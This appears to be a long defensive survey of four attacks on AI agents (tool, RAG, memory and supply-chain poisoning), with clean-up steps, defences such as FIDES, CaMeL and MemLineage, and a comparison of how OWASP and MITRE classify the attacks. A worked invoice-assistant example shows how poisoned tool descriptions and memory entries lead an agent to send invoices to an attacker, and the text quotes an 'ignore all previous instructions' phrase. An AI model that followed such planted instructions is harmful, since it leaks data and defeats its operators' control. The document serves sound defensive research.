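There is good evidence for some parts of the loop. *MemoryDojo* showed that a single agent can copy malicious content from one memory entry into later ones. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources on attacks against agents and found 18 distinct attacks on systems of several agents, all of which spread from one agent to another. This is partly because the review put an attack in this category only if interaction between agents was central to it. The count doesn't show how far such an attack would spread in a company.

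A self-sustaining epidemic among independently run agents is still a conjecture. Yang and colleagues derive the loop from a survey of existing research. Cisco's Idan Habler says in an interview (Help Net Security, *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, 2026) that one poisoned memory object can spread across sessions, users and subagents (agents to which another agent delegates part of a task). Cisco's published demonstration covers persistence across one user's projects and sessions, and mentions the spread of bad practices to teammates only as a risk. Zhang and colleagues did not test spread between agents.

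SANDWORM_MODE is a real worm that attacks AI assistants, but it doesn't settle the question either, because it replicates through malicious packages. The Viral Agent Loop requires language models to copy the attack in their own output.

### One chain through the invoice assistant

Suppose an invoice arrives on Monday in an unusual file format, and the assistant installs a package that can read it. The package's installation script adds a line to the assistant's memory file with an instruction to send the external auditor a copy of every invoice at a certain address. The script also connects the assistant to a new tool server, whose "invoice checker" tool has the same instruction in its description.

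On Tuesday, the assistant starts sending copies to the attacker and saves notes that it "sent the auditor a copy as usual". On Thursday, a clerk asks it to update the handbook page on invoices, and it adds the auditor's supposed address. The purchasing department's assistant searches the same handbook and starts sending copies there too.

On Friday, a researcher reports that the package is malicious, and the company uninstalls it. This removes the package's own files and prevents its script from running again, but the rest of the chain no longer depends on it.

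| Stage | What remains after the company uninstalls the package | What an investigator must check |
|---|---|---|
| The package's script runs | Any hooks or settings that the script changed | The installation log, the script itself, and every file it could write to, including the shell configuration |
| The script edits the memory file | The false preference | The memory files of every project, compared with copies from before Monday |
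| The script connects a tool server | The server and its malicious description | Every connected server and its address, compared with those the company approved |
| The assistant sends copies and saves notes | The notes, and the invoices the attacker already has | Mail logs, and all later memory entries that mention the address or the auditor |
| The assistant edits the handbook | The false address | The page's history, which agents retrieved it, and what those agents then wrote |

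Deleting the false preference as well would still leave the poisoned tool description, the notes and the handbook page, each of which could lead the assistant to send the next invoice to the attacker. The purchasing department's assistant never had the package, so a search of the company's software inventories would not show that it was affected.

The chain could also have begun with an email that the assistant saved as a memory. In that case the installation log would show nothing unusual, and the investigator would need the records of the session in which the entry first appeared. Those records should include the full tool results, because the assistant's answer to the clerk may not mention saving the memory, and a background check may not produce an answer. If the entry appeared when no session was writing to memory, another program or a person probably edited the file.

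### Cleaning up in the right order

The company should first stop the affected assistants and save copies of their memory, settings and logs, because deleting the entries straight away would destroy the evidence of where they came from. It should then remove anything that can restore the attack, such as a hook, before repairing the rest.

eSecurity Planet's *Claude Code MCP Attack Enables Persistent Token Theft* describes a case in which the order matters. A malicious package changes the addresses of the user's MCP servers so that their traffic passes through the attacker's proxy, which steals the access tokens. Replacing the tokens may not stop the attack if a hook keeps changing the addresses, since the new tokens can pass through the same proxy. A check that only looked for unfamiliar servers could miss this, because the servers' names might be the familiar ones.

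Restoring an old copy of the memory is simpler than judging every entry, but the copy has to predate the first malicious write. In the example, Sunday's backup is safe, but Wednesday's already contains the false preference and at least one of the notes. The company could restore Sunday's copy and review only the newer entries, to keep what the assistant has legitimately learned since Sunday.

Researchers have paid little attention to these repairs. Of the 452 safeguards that Truong-Le and colleagues found in their sources, 14 correct a compromised state, for example by cleaning memory or rolling back a dependency, and only 2 support recovery after an incident. The exact counts are uncertain because two independent coders agreed on the type of safeguard in 69% of the cases they compared, but the shortage is too large to be explained by their disagreements.

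After the clean-up, the company could give the assistant a dummy invoice in a new session and check the mail log for a copy to the attacker's address. One clean result would be weak evidence that the false preference is gone from the assistant's memory, because in Xie and colleagues' experiments, the agent found stored content only about half the time when it had to search for it.

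## Which defences work against more than one of these attacks?

Cleaning up after an attack is slow, so a company would rather stop it before the agent acts. The four attacks enter an agent in different places, and a company can put a check at each place.

| Attack | Where a check can stop it | What the check examines | What it could catch in the invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool poisoning | Tool registration, before a definition enters the context | Descriptions, schemas and changes since approval | The converter's instruction to email invoices |
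| RAG poisoning | Document ingestion and retrieval | Who added or edited a page, and which passages the search returns | The handbook page with a false address for the auditor |
| Memory poisoning | Memory write and read | The proposed entry, its source, and the entries the agent loads later | The false preference for sending copies |
| Supply-chain attack | Package installation and update | The publisher, the version, the code and any setup scripts | The update that makes the email connector copy messages |

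Each check examines different material. Hashing tool descriptions can't detect a false handbook page, filtering retrieved passages doesn't inspect the connector's code, and verifying the signature on the connector's package doesn't check what the assistant later saves to memory.

Chu states as a theorem that a control at one layer of an agent cannot detect an attack confined to another. But attacks often span more than one layer. If a malicious package writes a false preference into the assistant's memory file, a check on the memory as it loads could still catch the false preference after the check on packages has failed.

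*MCP-DPT* assigns each attack on MCP systems a primary defence and a fallback. The primary defence goes at the earliest place where somebody has enough information and authority to prevent the attack. The paper describes the application that hosts the agent as the last place where developers can program a check before a tool runs, yet most of the defences it reviewed protect the tools, and few protect the host.

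A check in the host can cover the converter's description, the handbook page and the false preference, because all three depend on the model calling the email tool.

### Tracking where content came from

Information-flow control is an established security technique that researchers have adapted to agents. It has three steps:

1. The software labels each piece of content by its origin. The clerk's request is trusted, and a supplier's email is untrusted.
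2. The software carries the labels through the agent's work. If the model writes a summary from the clerk's request and the supplier's email, the summary is untrusted too.
3. Before a sensitive tool call runs, the software checks its labels and refuses the call if it depends on untrusted content.

None of these steps requires anyone to recognise an attack. A crude command and a plausible false statement get the same label if they arrive in the same email. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends this approach for RAG, advising developers to keep using retrieval but preserve source information and prevent retrieved text from authorising actions.

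A simple version would make the invoice assistant almost useless. Once the assistant read a supplier's email, its whole context would count as untrusted, and the software would block it from emailing even the accounts department.

Willison's dual-LLM pattern avoids this by having one model plan the work and request tool calls while a second model, which can't call tools, reads any untrusted text. The planning model never sees that text. It refers to the supplier's email only by a placeholder, such as "email 1", and the software inserts the contents when a tool needs them.

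For example, the planner could query the second model about whether email 1 contains an invoice and accept only "yes" or "no". If the answer is yes, the planner requests that the attachment go to the accounts department. A malicious instruction in the email can make the second model give the wrong answer, but it can't pass a new recipient to the planner.

### CaMeL and FIDES

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, 2026) explains that two systems, CaMeL and FIDES, combine this separation with labels. In CaMeL, the plan is a program in a restricted version of Python. An interpreter runs the program, tracks the origin of each value and checks every tool call against the company's rules.

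*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with an ordinary sandbox. If a sandbox allows email, an injected instruction can send confidential data in a plausible-looking message. CaMeL can block that message based on where its contents or recipient came from. The paper also warns that even restricted Python has features that make strong guarantees difficult, and recommends a simpler language designed for security.

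CaMeL's developers tested it on AgentDojo. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that it was much more secure there than three simpler defences: removing tools the task doesn't need, marking outside text, and repeating the user's request after that text. The paper describes the loss of usefulness as comparatively modest.

Microsoft's FIDES labels content by both whether it is trustworthy and who may read it. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a text that combines them. A rule can therefore block an email because its recipient isn't allowed to read the contents, even if nobody has tampered with anything.

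Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks. They paired each task with every attack goal in the same simulated environment and ran GPT-4o as the model. After reviewing the results by hand, they counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without its rules, and none against FIDES with them.

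An ordinary agent that followed the same kind of rules also let no attacks through. The refusals therefore provide the security, and the separation into two models recovers some of the usefulness lost through refusing. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent, with rules | FIDES, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
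| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Simple average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent, which is the gap in percentage points between the last two columns. FIDES completed far fewer tasks than an agent that has no rules. Some of this loss was intended, since many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Some of it occurred because GPT-4o confused the placeholders. With o1, a stronger model at the time, the travel result rose from 41% to 68%, so the loss might be smaller with current models.

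The perfect security result also depends on the labels. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark targeted it, but a company has no list of the attacks it will face. A dishonest employee can plant a false address in a handbook that the company labels as trusted, but if the company labels the handbook as untrusted, the assistant can't use it to decide where to send anything.

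The zero result also leaves out some harm. AgentDojo's automatic scoring still counted three successful attacks against FIDES with its rules in force. In their review, Costa and colleagues dismissed cases where the rules had blocked the call or permitted the action. They also dismissed cases where the attack changed only the wording of a text, though a false summary could still mislead the clerk.

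### Tool descriptions and other agents

Costa and colleagues assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so their results don't apply to the malicious currency converter. Labelling its description as untrusted wouldn't work, because the planning model reads the description before every step, so everything the model produced would be untrusted too.

*Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) describes Tool-Guard, a defence that isolates the planning step. The researchers tested it against an attack that poisons the descriptions of tools that aren't critical to the agent's work to trigger harmful calls. Tool-Guard reduced the attack's success to negligible levels on AgentDojo and on a second benchmark with more than 400 tools, and most models stayed about as useful as before. The models included GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which are now old.

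Labels can also follow content from one agent to another. *Agentic AI Defense* (2026) proposes software that signs a label for each MCP tool result and passes the label on when an agent relays the result. The software blocks the receiving agent's critical calls if untrusted content has entered its context. This could stop an attack from spreading between a company's assistants if all their messages pass through the same software. But it is as strict as the simple version of information-flow control, so it could block many legitimate emails.

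### Keeping the labels in memory

The source labels that Dash and colleagues propose for memories are useful only if they survive every summary and new session. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) points out that FIDES erases its labels at the end of each run, and proposes a system that stores labels with the memory.

MemLineage records who wrote each memory entry, how far to trust it and which earlier entries it came from. A digital signature makes later tampering detectable. The assistant may still use an entry derived from untrusted content to answer a question, but the software blocks sensitive actions that depend on it.

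Ouyang and Hou compared MemLineage with no defence and with signatures alone. They used three scripted attacks.

| Defence | Entry from an unregistered writer | Poisoned entry saved under the agent's name | False content that survives only in a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Signatures only | Blocked | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| MemLineage | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

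Signatures alone fail in the last two columns because the agent itself wrote those entries, and a signature proves who wrote an entry but not where its contents came from. These tests used fixed scripts instead of a language model, so they show that the mechanism works as designed but don't measure how often an attack would succeed.

Another test examined an attack that passed from RAG into memory. The agent retrieved a document from an outside vendor, saved a summary, and read only the summary in a later session. Without a defence, GPT-5.3 Codex took the harmful action in 5 of 20 trials and GPT-5.4 mini in 2 of 10. With MemLineage, neither model did. Because the samples are small, the true rates with MemLineage could be as high as 16% for GPT-5.3 Codex and 28% for GPT-5.4 mini.

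MemLineage's weak point is deciding which earlier entries influenced a new one. It can simply count every retrieved entry as an influence, or it can have a language model score each entry's influence from 0 to 1. An untrusted label passes to the new entry only if the score is above a threshold. Ouyang and Hou consider a chain of summaries in which the score at step k is

0.9 × 0.7^(k − 1).

With a threshold of 0.3, the label remains after the third summary, when the score is about 0.44. After the fifth, the score is about 0.22, so the label disappears and the software treats the entry as trusted. An attacker could exploit this by getting the false claim summarised repeatedly. The label also disappears if the software fails to record the source.

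A stricter setting blocks sensitive actions that rely on entries with no recorded source. In Ouyang and Hou's analysis, this also blocks an email the user had legitimately asked the agent to remember to send.

MemLineage assumes that the attacker can't alter the agent's software or steal its signing keys. A package that runs with the user's permissions, as in Cisco's demonstration, might be able to do both.

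*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes a related system that also bases what a memory entry may authorise on the entry's origin. The paper compares five kinds of defence on eight models, using a direct attack and three ways of disguising an entry's origin, such as summarising it. Only this system stopped every attack, with no successes in 192 attempts for each method, and it allowed all the legitimate actions in the test. Each check took about a millionth of a second, whereas a language model took about two seconds to judge the content.

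### One rule for the invoice assistant

A company can get some of this protection without a complete labelling system. For example, it could add a rule that invoices may go only to approved addresses. The host application would then check the recipients of every email against a list of those addresses before running the email tool.

| Attack | What the host checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The converter's description redirects invoices | An email to the attacker | Refused |
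| The handbook gives a false address for the auditor | An email to the attacker | Refused |
| The assistant's memory holds a false preference | An email to the attacker | Refused |
| An update makes the connector copy messages | An email to the accounts department | Allowed, after which the connector adds the attacker |

The list of approved addresses has to be stored where the assistant can't change it. If the host took it from the handbook or the assistant's memory, an attacker who poisoned either one could approve their own address. A named employee could maintain the list instead and confirm any change by calling the supplier or auditor on a known number.

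The rule also has to cover every tool that can send data out of the company. In the original Cursor demonstration, the agent sent the stolen text out through an extra argument to the addition tool. A malicious currency converter could require the full text of an invoice as input, and a rule about email recipients wouldn't catch that. The host could limit the converter's input to an amount and two currency codes.

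The company needs a check outside the connector to stop the connector from adding a recipient. The company could let the connector connect only to its own mail server, and have that server compare the final recipients with the approved list. Without the network restriction, the connector's code could bypass the mail server and upload the invoices to the attacker's website.

With both measures, the same rule covers all four routes to this one outcome. It doesn't protect against a false exchange rate, or against an approved supplier who tricks the assistant into sending a competitor's invoices. FIDES's labels for permitted readers could prevent that leak if the company labelled each invoice correctly.

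Checking each parameter value also lets an agent do more legitimate work than refusing every action after it has read something untrusted. Ouyang and Hou scripted 13 legitimate actions in contexts that mixed trusted and untrusted content. A rule based on the whole context allowed none. Checking each value allowed 9, in some cases by replacing the attacker's value with a trusted one, and still blocked all 13 of the attacker's values.

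The replacement depends on a trusted source. When Ouyang and Hou tried it on AgentDojo's banking tasks, the correct payment details came from the benchmark's answers. A company would need to get them from reliable bank records or contact lists.

*Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (2026) studies this kind of attack, in which the agent calls a legitimate tool with a value the attacker chose. Its benchmark has 144 paired cases based on AgentDojo and counts an attack as successful if the attacker's value appears in the executed tool call. For the invoice assistant, that is a better measure than whether the model repeated a false address in its answer.

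### Limiting permissions

The approved list is an example of least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the permissions it needs for its job. In their survey of run-time attacks, Yang and colleagues observe that developers often give agents broad permissions and long-lived credentials so that tasks don't fail halfway. An attacker who takes control of the agent by any route then gets all of those permissions.

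The invoice assistant could have an email account that can send only within the company, a credential that expires each evening, and read-only access to the handbook. Read-only access would have stopped it from passing the false address to the purchasing department's assistant. If the mail service enforces the account's limits, they also apply to malicious connector code that uses the account.

These measures limit the damage but leave the false preference or malicious description in place. Truong-Le and colleagues say the same of sandboxes and approval prompts. In their review, only 48 of 452 safeguards were meant to limit damage, while 247 were meant to prevent attacks and 141 to detect them.

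Least privilege is also harder to apply to general-purpose assistants. The invoice assistant has a predictable job, while a coding agent may need to read many files, install packages and contact new websites.

### What a person can approve

The company could have a clerk approve every email to a new address. Like the approved list, this could stop an attack through a tool description, a document or a memory, but the clerk can only judge what the approval prompt contains.

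Suppose the prompt shows the attacker's address and describes it as the external auditor's. The clerk might look it up in the handbook and find the same false address. She would be more likely to notice the deception if the prompt also showed that the address came from a supplier's email on 3 March and isn't on the approved list. A system that tracks labels already has this information, but it is an open question whether showing it would lead people to better decisions.

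The prompt may also hide part of a long argument, and people tire of frequent prompts. A company would do better to block clearly forbidden actions automatically and ask the clerk only about unusual ones, such as the first invoice to a newly approved auditor.

Against the malicious connector, approval helps only if the mail server holds the final message for the clerk after the connector's code has run.

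### Detectors and attackers who adapt

A detector that examines text for malicious instructions could in principle work when a tool is registered, when text is retrieved and when a memory is written. In MPBench's tests, however, detectors missed many of the attacks that read like ordinary content. False facts are hard to detect at all three points because they also read like ordinary content.

An attacker can also change the text after learning how the detector works. Researchers allow this in adaptive tests, instead of reusing a fixed set of attacks. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) concludes that data filtering and similar defences against poisoning offer some protection but have limited effect on adaptive attacks. Pulipaka and colleagues found the same with some models when they redesigned their memory attack.

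An attack may get past a detector it wasn't designed to evade. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) cites findings that neither moderation tools such as Llama Guard nor attempts to clean the stored memories were effective against MINJA, because the attack's text contains plausible reasoning and looks harmless in context. It adds that few experiments have measured how well such defences work.

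A company can still use detectors to catch careless attacks and alert its security team. But it shouldn't allow an email to a new address just because a detector found nothing suspicious in the text containing the request.

Defences based on origin don't depend on wording in the same way, but they also need testing against attacks that adapt to them. An attacker could try to make MemLineage lose a label or persuade an employee to approve a false address. Ouyang and Hou used fixed attacks for their main results. They examined several ways around their own system but left a full test with adaptive attacks for later work.

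### No common test

No published study appears to have tested a single defence against all four attacks on the same agent. The FIDES evaluation assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy, while the Tool-Guard evaluation concentrates on poisoned ones. MemLineage covers memory poisoning and one route from a retrieved document into memory, but assumes that the agent's own software is sound.

*Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) has a broader benchmark than most, covering attacks that persist in a session, in long-term memory or in a skill. It lists AgentPoison, MINJA and *Hidden in Memory* as covering memory but not skills. Its three categories don't include separate ones for poisoned tool definitions or poisoned document stores.

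Truong-Le and colleagues also found no single safeguard that protected against every class of attack in the 98 sources they reviewed. The sources paired a safeguard with an attack in 660 cases but tested only 278 of these pairs. Truong-Le and colleagues rated the protection as strong in 32 of the tested pairs, partial in 107 and limited in 139.

A single test could run all four attacks against one invoice assistant and count how many invoices reached the attacker's server. It would also need to count how many legitimate invoices the assistant still processed, because otherwise a defence that blocked every email would get a perfect score.

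## Why do security lists and studies put these attacks in different categories?

Studies of defences each cover only some of the four attacks, partly because researchers and security organisations classify the attacks separately. They also disagree about how to classify them. For example, OWASP puts poisoned tool descriptions under the supply chain in one list but gives tool poisoning its own entry in another.

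### Where the lists put each attack

OWASP publishes three top-ten lists that apply to agents. The list for agentic applications, from December 2025, numbers its risks ASI01 to ASI10. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, who helped lead the list, announced it in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. They link ASI04 (agentic supply chain vulnerabilities) to poisoned components that an agent loads at runtime, and ASI06 (memory and context poisoning) to changes in behaviour that last long after the first interaction.

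Guides from security companies classify the other attacks more precisely. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI04* lists malicious instructions in tool metadata under ASI04, and Snyk's *Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities* counts tool definitions as part of the supply chain, along with packages, models and datasets. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06* puts poisoned RAG stores and poisoned memories in the same entry.

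OWASP's beta list for MCP separates tool poisoning (MCP03) from software supply-chain attacks (MCP04). According to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the 2026 version of OWASP's list for applications built on language models includes supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, and vector and embedding weaknesses. None of its ten categories is specifically about tools or long-term memory.

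MITRE ATLAS catalogues attackers' techniques instead of ranking ten risks. It has entries for RAG poisoning and supply-chain compromise, and several that concern agents. The *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* entry covers changes to the tools an agent already uses. The *AI Agent Context Poisoning* entry has one variant for long-term memory and another for earlier messages in the same conversation.

Yang and colleagues use only two main categories, the data supply chain and the tool supply chain. The data supply chain covers what an agent reads, and they divide attacks on it into those that end with the session and those that carry over to later sessions. The tool supply chain covers what an agent can do, and they divide attacks on it by phase, depending on whether the attacker interferes with the choice of a tool, its code or the way the agent calls it.

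The table compares these schemes. Where a list has no entry for an attack, the table gives the closest one.

| Attack | OWASP agentic list | OWASP MCP list | OWASP LLM list (2026) | MITRE ATLAS | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool poisoning | ASI04, supply chain | MCP03, tool poisoning | Closest: prompt injection | AI Agent Tool Poisoning, Poisoned AI Agent Tool | Tool supply chain |
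| RAG poisoning | ASI06, memory and context | Closest: MCP06, prompt injection | Closest: vector and embedding weaknesses | RAG Poisoning, AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning | Data supply chain, across sessions |
| Memory poisoning | ASI06, memory and context | Closest: MCP10, context injection and over-sharing | No clear entry | AI Agent Context Poisoning | Data supply chain, across sessions |
| Malicious package | ASI04, supply chain | MCP04, supply chain | Supply chain risks | AI Supply Chain Compromise | Tool supply chain |

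The two OWASP lists probably treat tool poisoning differently because they differ in scope. The agentic list covers all the risks of agents in ten entries, including agents that mislead their human operators, so it groups poisoned tools with other third-party components. The MCP list covers a single protocol whose main purpose is to offer tools, so it has room for a separate entry on tool poisoning.

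No category in the MCP list fits memory poisoning well. The title of MCP10 mentions context injection, but OWASP's description covers sensitive information leaking from one task, user or agent to another. A false preference in the invoice assistant's memory can do damage even if nothing has leaked.

### One malicious tool under every scheme

Suppose an attacker publishes a currency converter in a public registry, and the company installs it. The converter's description includes an instruction to save to memory that the clerk wants every invoice copied to the external auditor, and it lists the attacker's address as the auditor's. The model saves this. The company removes the converter a week later, but the assistant is still sending invoices to the attacker the following month.

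| Scheme | Where this attack belongs | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP agentic list | ASI04 for the converter, ASI06 for the saved preference | The route into the agent, and how long the effect lasts |
| OWASP MCP list | MCP03, and arguably MCP04 because the company installed the converter as a dependency | The corrupted component, and the route |
| OWASP LLM list | Prompt injection and supply chain risks | How the text takes effect, and the route |
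| MITRE ATLAS | Supply-chain compromise, then context poisoning | The attacker's technique at each step |
| Yang and colleagues | Tool supply chain for the converter, data supply chain for the preference | The corrupted component, then the phase or the duration |
| Wang and colleagues | Tool poisoning, as a special form of indirect prompt injection | Where the model read the malicious text |

Neither of MITRE ATLAS's entries for malicious tools fits this attack exactly. *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* involves compromising a harmless tool already in the agent's environment, but this converter was malicious when the company installed it. *Poisoned AI Agent Tool* covers tools that arrive from outside, but it describes a victim who invokes the tool, and the model can save the false preference without ever calling the converter. The memory variant of context poisoning fits much better, since it consists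 of getting a model to add instructions or preferences to memory.

The converter doesn't fit neatly into Yang and colleagues' phases either. Their discovery phase covers descriptions that get the wrong tool selected, as in ToolHijacker, but this attacker doesn't need the model to select the converter. The implementation phase covers malicious code, and the converter has none. That leaves the invocation phase, which includes attacks that put the attacker's values into a call to a legitimate tool, in this case the one that saves memories.

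### What the categories sort by

The converter came through a registry, its description was the corrupted component, and the false preference outlasted it. All three facts can be true of one attack, so schemes that emphasise different ones don't contradict one another. ASI04 is mainly about the route the attack took, MCP03 about the component it corrupted, and ASI06 about how long its effect lasted. MITRE describes tool poisoning by the attacker's purpose, which is persistence, or continued influence over the agent.

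A list sorted by only one of these could put most attacks in a single entry. The agentic list mixes several, so some attacks will always fit two or more entries.

Microsoft's *Securing AI agents* (2026) gives the example of a finance department whose agent handles supplier invoices and uses a third-party MCP server to check bank details. An update to the server leaves the tool's name and its summary for users unchanged, but adds hidden instructions to the description that the model reads. The next time an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent collects the last 30 unpaid invoices and sends a summary of them to the server in an extra parameter.

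Microsoft classifies this attack as both tool misuse (ASI02) and a supply-chain vulnerability (ASI04). Tool misuse describes what the agent did with tools it was allowed to use, and supply-chain vulnerability describes how the instructions reached it. The attack would also fit Microsoft's short definition of agent goal hijack (ASI01), which includes redirecting an agent's plans through injected instructions. Microsoft presents the case as an attack pattern and doesn't name an affected organisation.

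People can also reasonably classify the same attack differently. In Cisco's demonstration with Claude Code, an npm package rewrote the agent's memory files during installation. This is a supply-chain attack if classified by how it reached the agent. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) assigns it to ASI06, the memory-poisoning category, because the corrupted context remains available and keeps influencing the agent's behaviour. The person who wrote the post co-leads the ASI06 entry and took part in the Cisco research. Someone responsible for ASI04, the supply-chain category, could have argued equally well for putting the attack there.

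The disagreement over an attack on GitHub's MCP tools is harder to reconcile. Sotiropoulos and colleagues list "GitHub MCP exploit" as an example of ASI04. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a taxonomy of 38 threats to MCP systems, describes what appears to be the same attack. In its account, attackers put malicious files in public GitHub repositories. When a developer's assistant read such a file through a GitHub tool, the file's instructions led the assistant to use a second tool to take data from private repositories.

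Shen and colleagues use this case as evidence for indirect prompt injection and for attacks that chain together individually harmless tools. If their account is right, no package, server or tool description was malicious. The case then counts as a supply-chain attack only if the supply chain includes the documents an agent reads, as it does for Yang and colleagues. A company that took the OWASP example literally might vet its MCP servers more carefully, but that would not have stopped a legitimate server from delivering a malicious file.

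### Different people control the defences

Classifying attacks by who can stop them helps reports reach somebody who can act on them. In the invoice company, one team might approve packages, another might maintain the handbook, and the assistant's developers might decide what it may save to memory.

Shen and colleagues group threats mainly by "remediation surface", so that threats needing the same kind of countermeasure share a category. They put malicious text in a tool description in the first category and recommend checking the description and removing commands from it. The third category includes rug pulls, server impersonation and supply-chain compromise, for which they recommend measures such as signing.

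As a result, the same malicious sentence can fall into either category. It belongs in the first if it was already in the converter's description when the company approved the tool in March, and in the third if the supplier added it in June. This distinction matches how the defences work, since pinning would catch only the change in June.

The taxonomy doesn't always follow its own rule. Its third category also includes ordinary web vulnerabilities, which Shen and colleagues say require secure coding instead of signatures. They also say that some threats, such as rug pulls, fall under several entries in OWASP's agentic list without precisely matching any one, which makes the list less useful to an engineer choosing a countermeasure.

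Yang and colleagues argue for a unified view of these attacks, but the existing defences they review are specific to each component. These include allowlists against packages with invented names, signed inventories against corrupted dependencies, audits of memory writes, and statistical filters for poisoned documents. Even if RAG and memory poisoning were classified together, a document filter would not check memory writes.

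Dividing responsibility can leave a gap, as in Microsoft's finance example. The team's service owner reviewed and approved the third-party server, but nobody did a separate security review, and the later change to the tool's description didn't trigger a new approval. Microsoft advises treating the server as a production dependency and its tool descriptions as system prompts. A company that did this would apply both software rules and instruction rules to the same tool, and would have to name someone responsible for each.

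### Different attackers need different access

A study of an attack has to specify what the attacker can do. Wang and colleagues assume that a malicious MCP server is connected alongside a legitimate one. Zou and colleagues assume that the attacker can add texts to a document collection. Dash and colleagues assume that the attacker can put text in an email or document but can't send the agent messages as the user.

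These limits affect what the results mean. If a study tests an attacker who can edit the handbook, the company can learn little from that attacker's success rate about a supplier who can only send email.

Yang and colleagues instead assume an attacker who can influence both data and tools. Their "runtime supplier" can plant content in public sources and publish deceptive tools, but can't alter the model's weights, its system prompt or the computers it runs on. In their travel example, one attacker could have written both the blog post and the Python library it recommends. A study limited to either documents or packages would cover only part of that attack.

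The attacker's level of access can't explain the four names because it varies too much within each category. A memory-poisoning attacker may have only the clerk's email address, or may have a package that runs with the clerk's permissions. In RAG poisoning, the attacker in PoisonedRAG's black-box setting has far less access than the attacker in AgentPoison, and has more in common with the attacker in ToolHijacker.

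A study should therefore state the attacker's access as well as the attack's name. A company that reads only "memory poisoning" in a report can't tell whether the attack would come through its email or its package manager.

### Studies measure different things

A stronger reason to study these attacks separately is that they need different tests. Wang and colleagues consider tool poisoning a form of indirect prompt injection, but they still built a new benchmark for it. They justify this by noting that InjecAgent's malicious instructions almost never worked when moved from tool results into tool descriptions.

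Stronger wording alone would probably not have made the reused instructions work. When Wang and colleagues added an emphatic phrase to their own attacks, such as a command to ignore all previous instructions, the average success rate rose by only 2.0 to 2.6 percentage points. Still, the reused instructions' failure doesn't show which channel is more dangerous. To find that out, someone would have to write equally good attacks for both channels and test them on the same tasks.

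Studies of the four attacks also measure them at different stages. A registry audit could count the converter that plants a false preference as one malicious tool, even if nobody had installed it. Wang and colleagues' method would count a success when the model called the memory tool with the attacker's text. A memory benchmark would start a new session and check whether the preference changed the assistant's behavior.

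Each study measures one part of the same attack:

chance of harm = chance of installation × chance that the model saves the preference × chance that the assistant later acts on it.

The second factor applies only to companies that installed the converter, and the third only to assistants that saved the preference. As an invented example, suppose 5% of the targeted companies install the converter, the model saves the preference in 40% of those cases, and the assistant later acts on half of the saved preferences. The attack then harms 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 1% of the targeted companies. Using real figures from three separate studies would be risky, because the studies probably used different models, and a preference saved from a tool description might be worded differently from one saved from an email.

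Separate measurements are still useful because they show which step to fix, as Xie and colleagues' three rates did for stored injections. Measuring the whole attack would require one test that installs the converter and keeps the same assistant running through later sessions.

### The names have separate histories

Some of these categories are separate because researchers discovered the attacks at different times. Zou et al. and Chen et al. published attacks on document stores in 2024. Invariant Labs named tool poisoning in April 2025, after MCP made it common for agents to load tool descriptions from outside suppliers.

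Attacks through packages have a longer history. *Package Security Problems for AI Agents* (Nesbitt, 2026) compares them with earlier failures of ordinary software. In 2022, for example, projects that hadn't fixed an exact version of the colors.js library automatically picked up a sabotaged release. Nesbitt argues that agent platforms are rebuilding package management from scratch and repeating its old mistakes. OpenClaw accumulated 238 CVEs (published records of security flaws) between February and early April 2026. Some of these flaws let a malicious skill archive write files outside its installation folder, a problem that developers of package managers already knew well.

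According to PointGuard AI, ASI04 extends the supply-chain entry in OWASP's 2025 list for language models, while ASI06, the memory entry, builds on three entries in that list: prompt injection, data and model poisoning, and vector and embedding weaknesses. This may be why ASI06 includes RAG stores.

A new attack can also be misclassified when it has to fit into an older catalogue. Shen and colleagues point out that tool description poisoning would have to go under "Supply Chain Compromise" in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on conventional computer systems, even though the mechanism is entirely different. Their comparison of frameworks leaves out ATLAS and OWASP's MCP list, which both have an entry for tool poisoning, so existing frameworks cover the attack better than the comparison suggests.

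Researchers don't agree on how to label individual papers. AgentPoison's full title refers to poisoning "memory or knowledge bases". Yang and colleagues discuss it under knowledge bases, while *Plant, Persist, Trigger* lists it as an attack on memory. Yang and colleagues first cite PoisonedRAG as an example of poisoning a memory that the agent updates itself, and later discuss it under knowledge bases. In the PoisonedRAG experiments, the agent only searched the collections, and Zou and colleagues added the false texts to them.

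The attacks have different names for historical reasons, but history is the weakest reason for a company to classify them separately. The separate names can also lead researchers to overlook earlier work. For example, ToolHijacker and PoisonedRAG work in much the same way, but someone who searched only for papers on tool security could easily miss PoisonedRAG.

### Hidden chains and double counting

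Yang and colleagues object that researchers typically study these attacks in isolation, although data intake, memory updates and tool calls depend on one another. A defence that treats each of these steps separately can miss an attack in which the output of one becomes the input of the next.

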